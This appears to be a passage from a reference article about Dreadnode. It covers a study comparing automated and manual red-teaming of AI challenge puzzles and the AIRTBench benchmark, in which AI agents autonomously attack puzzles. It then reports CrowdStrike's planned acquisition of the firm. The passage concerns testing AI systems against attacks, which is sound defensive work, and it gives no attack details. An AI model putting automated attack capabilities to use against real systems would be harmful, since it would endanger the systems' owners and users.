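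The researchers relied partly on language models to classify the less obvious sessions. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o labelled 881. Mulla and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. They also found that people working by hand were often 5.2 times faster on the puzzles they solved, and recommended having people devise a strategy and programs carry it out.

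Automation in this study meant using a program to send messages, so the results lend some support to tools like PyRIT but do not show that an AI agent can choose attacks well. AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark that Dheekonda and colleagues also cite, is more relevant to that question. It has 70 puzzles that AI agents attack on their own, and the leading models of the time solved up to 61% of them.

### Sale to CrowdStrike

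In early November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode. It did not disclose the price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million. CrowdStrike agreed at the same time to buy Fiddler AI, which monitors AI agents, for a reported $400 million.

CrowdStrike plans to add Dreadnode's automated testing to Falcon, its main security platform. According to its announcement, *CrowdStrike to Acquire Dreadnode to Advance AI Trust* (2026), the aim is to let customers find and fix weaknesses in AI models, applications and agents before deploying them. Otto reported that Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods, over twice the minimum given in the May paper, though the two counts may not use the same definition.

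CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and partly in its own stock, delivered in stages. On 4 November, *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) still called it a planned purchase. Subject to the usual approvals, the companies expect to complete it in CrowdStrike's fourth fiscal quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027. Otto quotes Brad Palm, one of Mulla's co-authors, as Dreadnode's chief executive and does not mention Dheekonda. There is no public information on whether Dheekonda will move to CrowdStrike.
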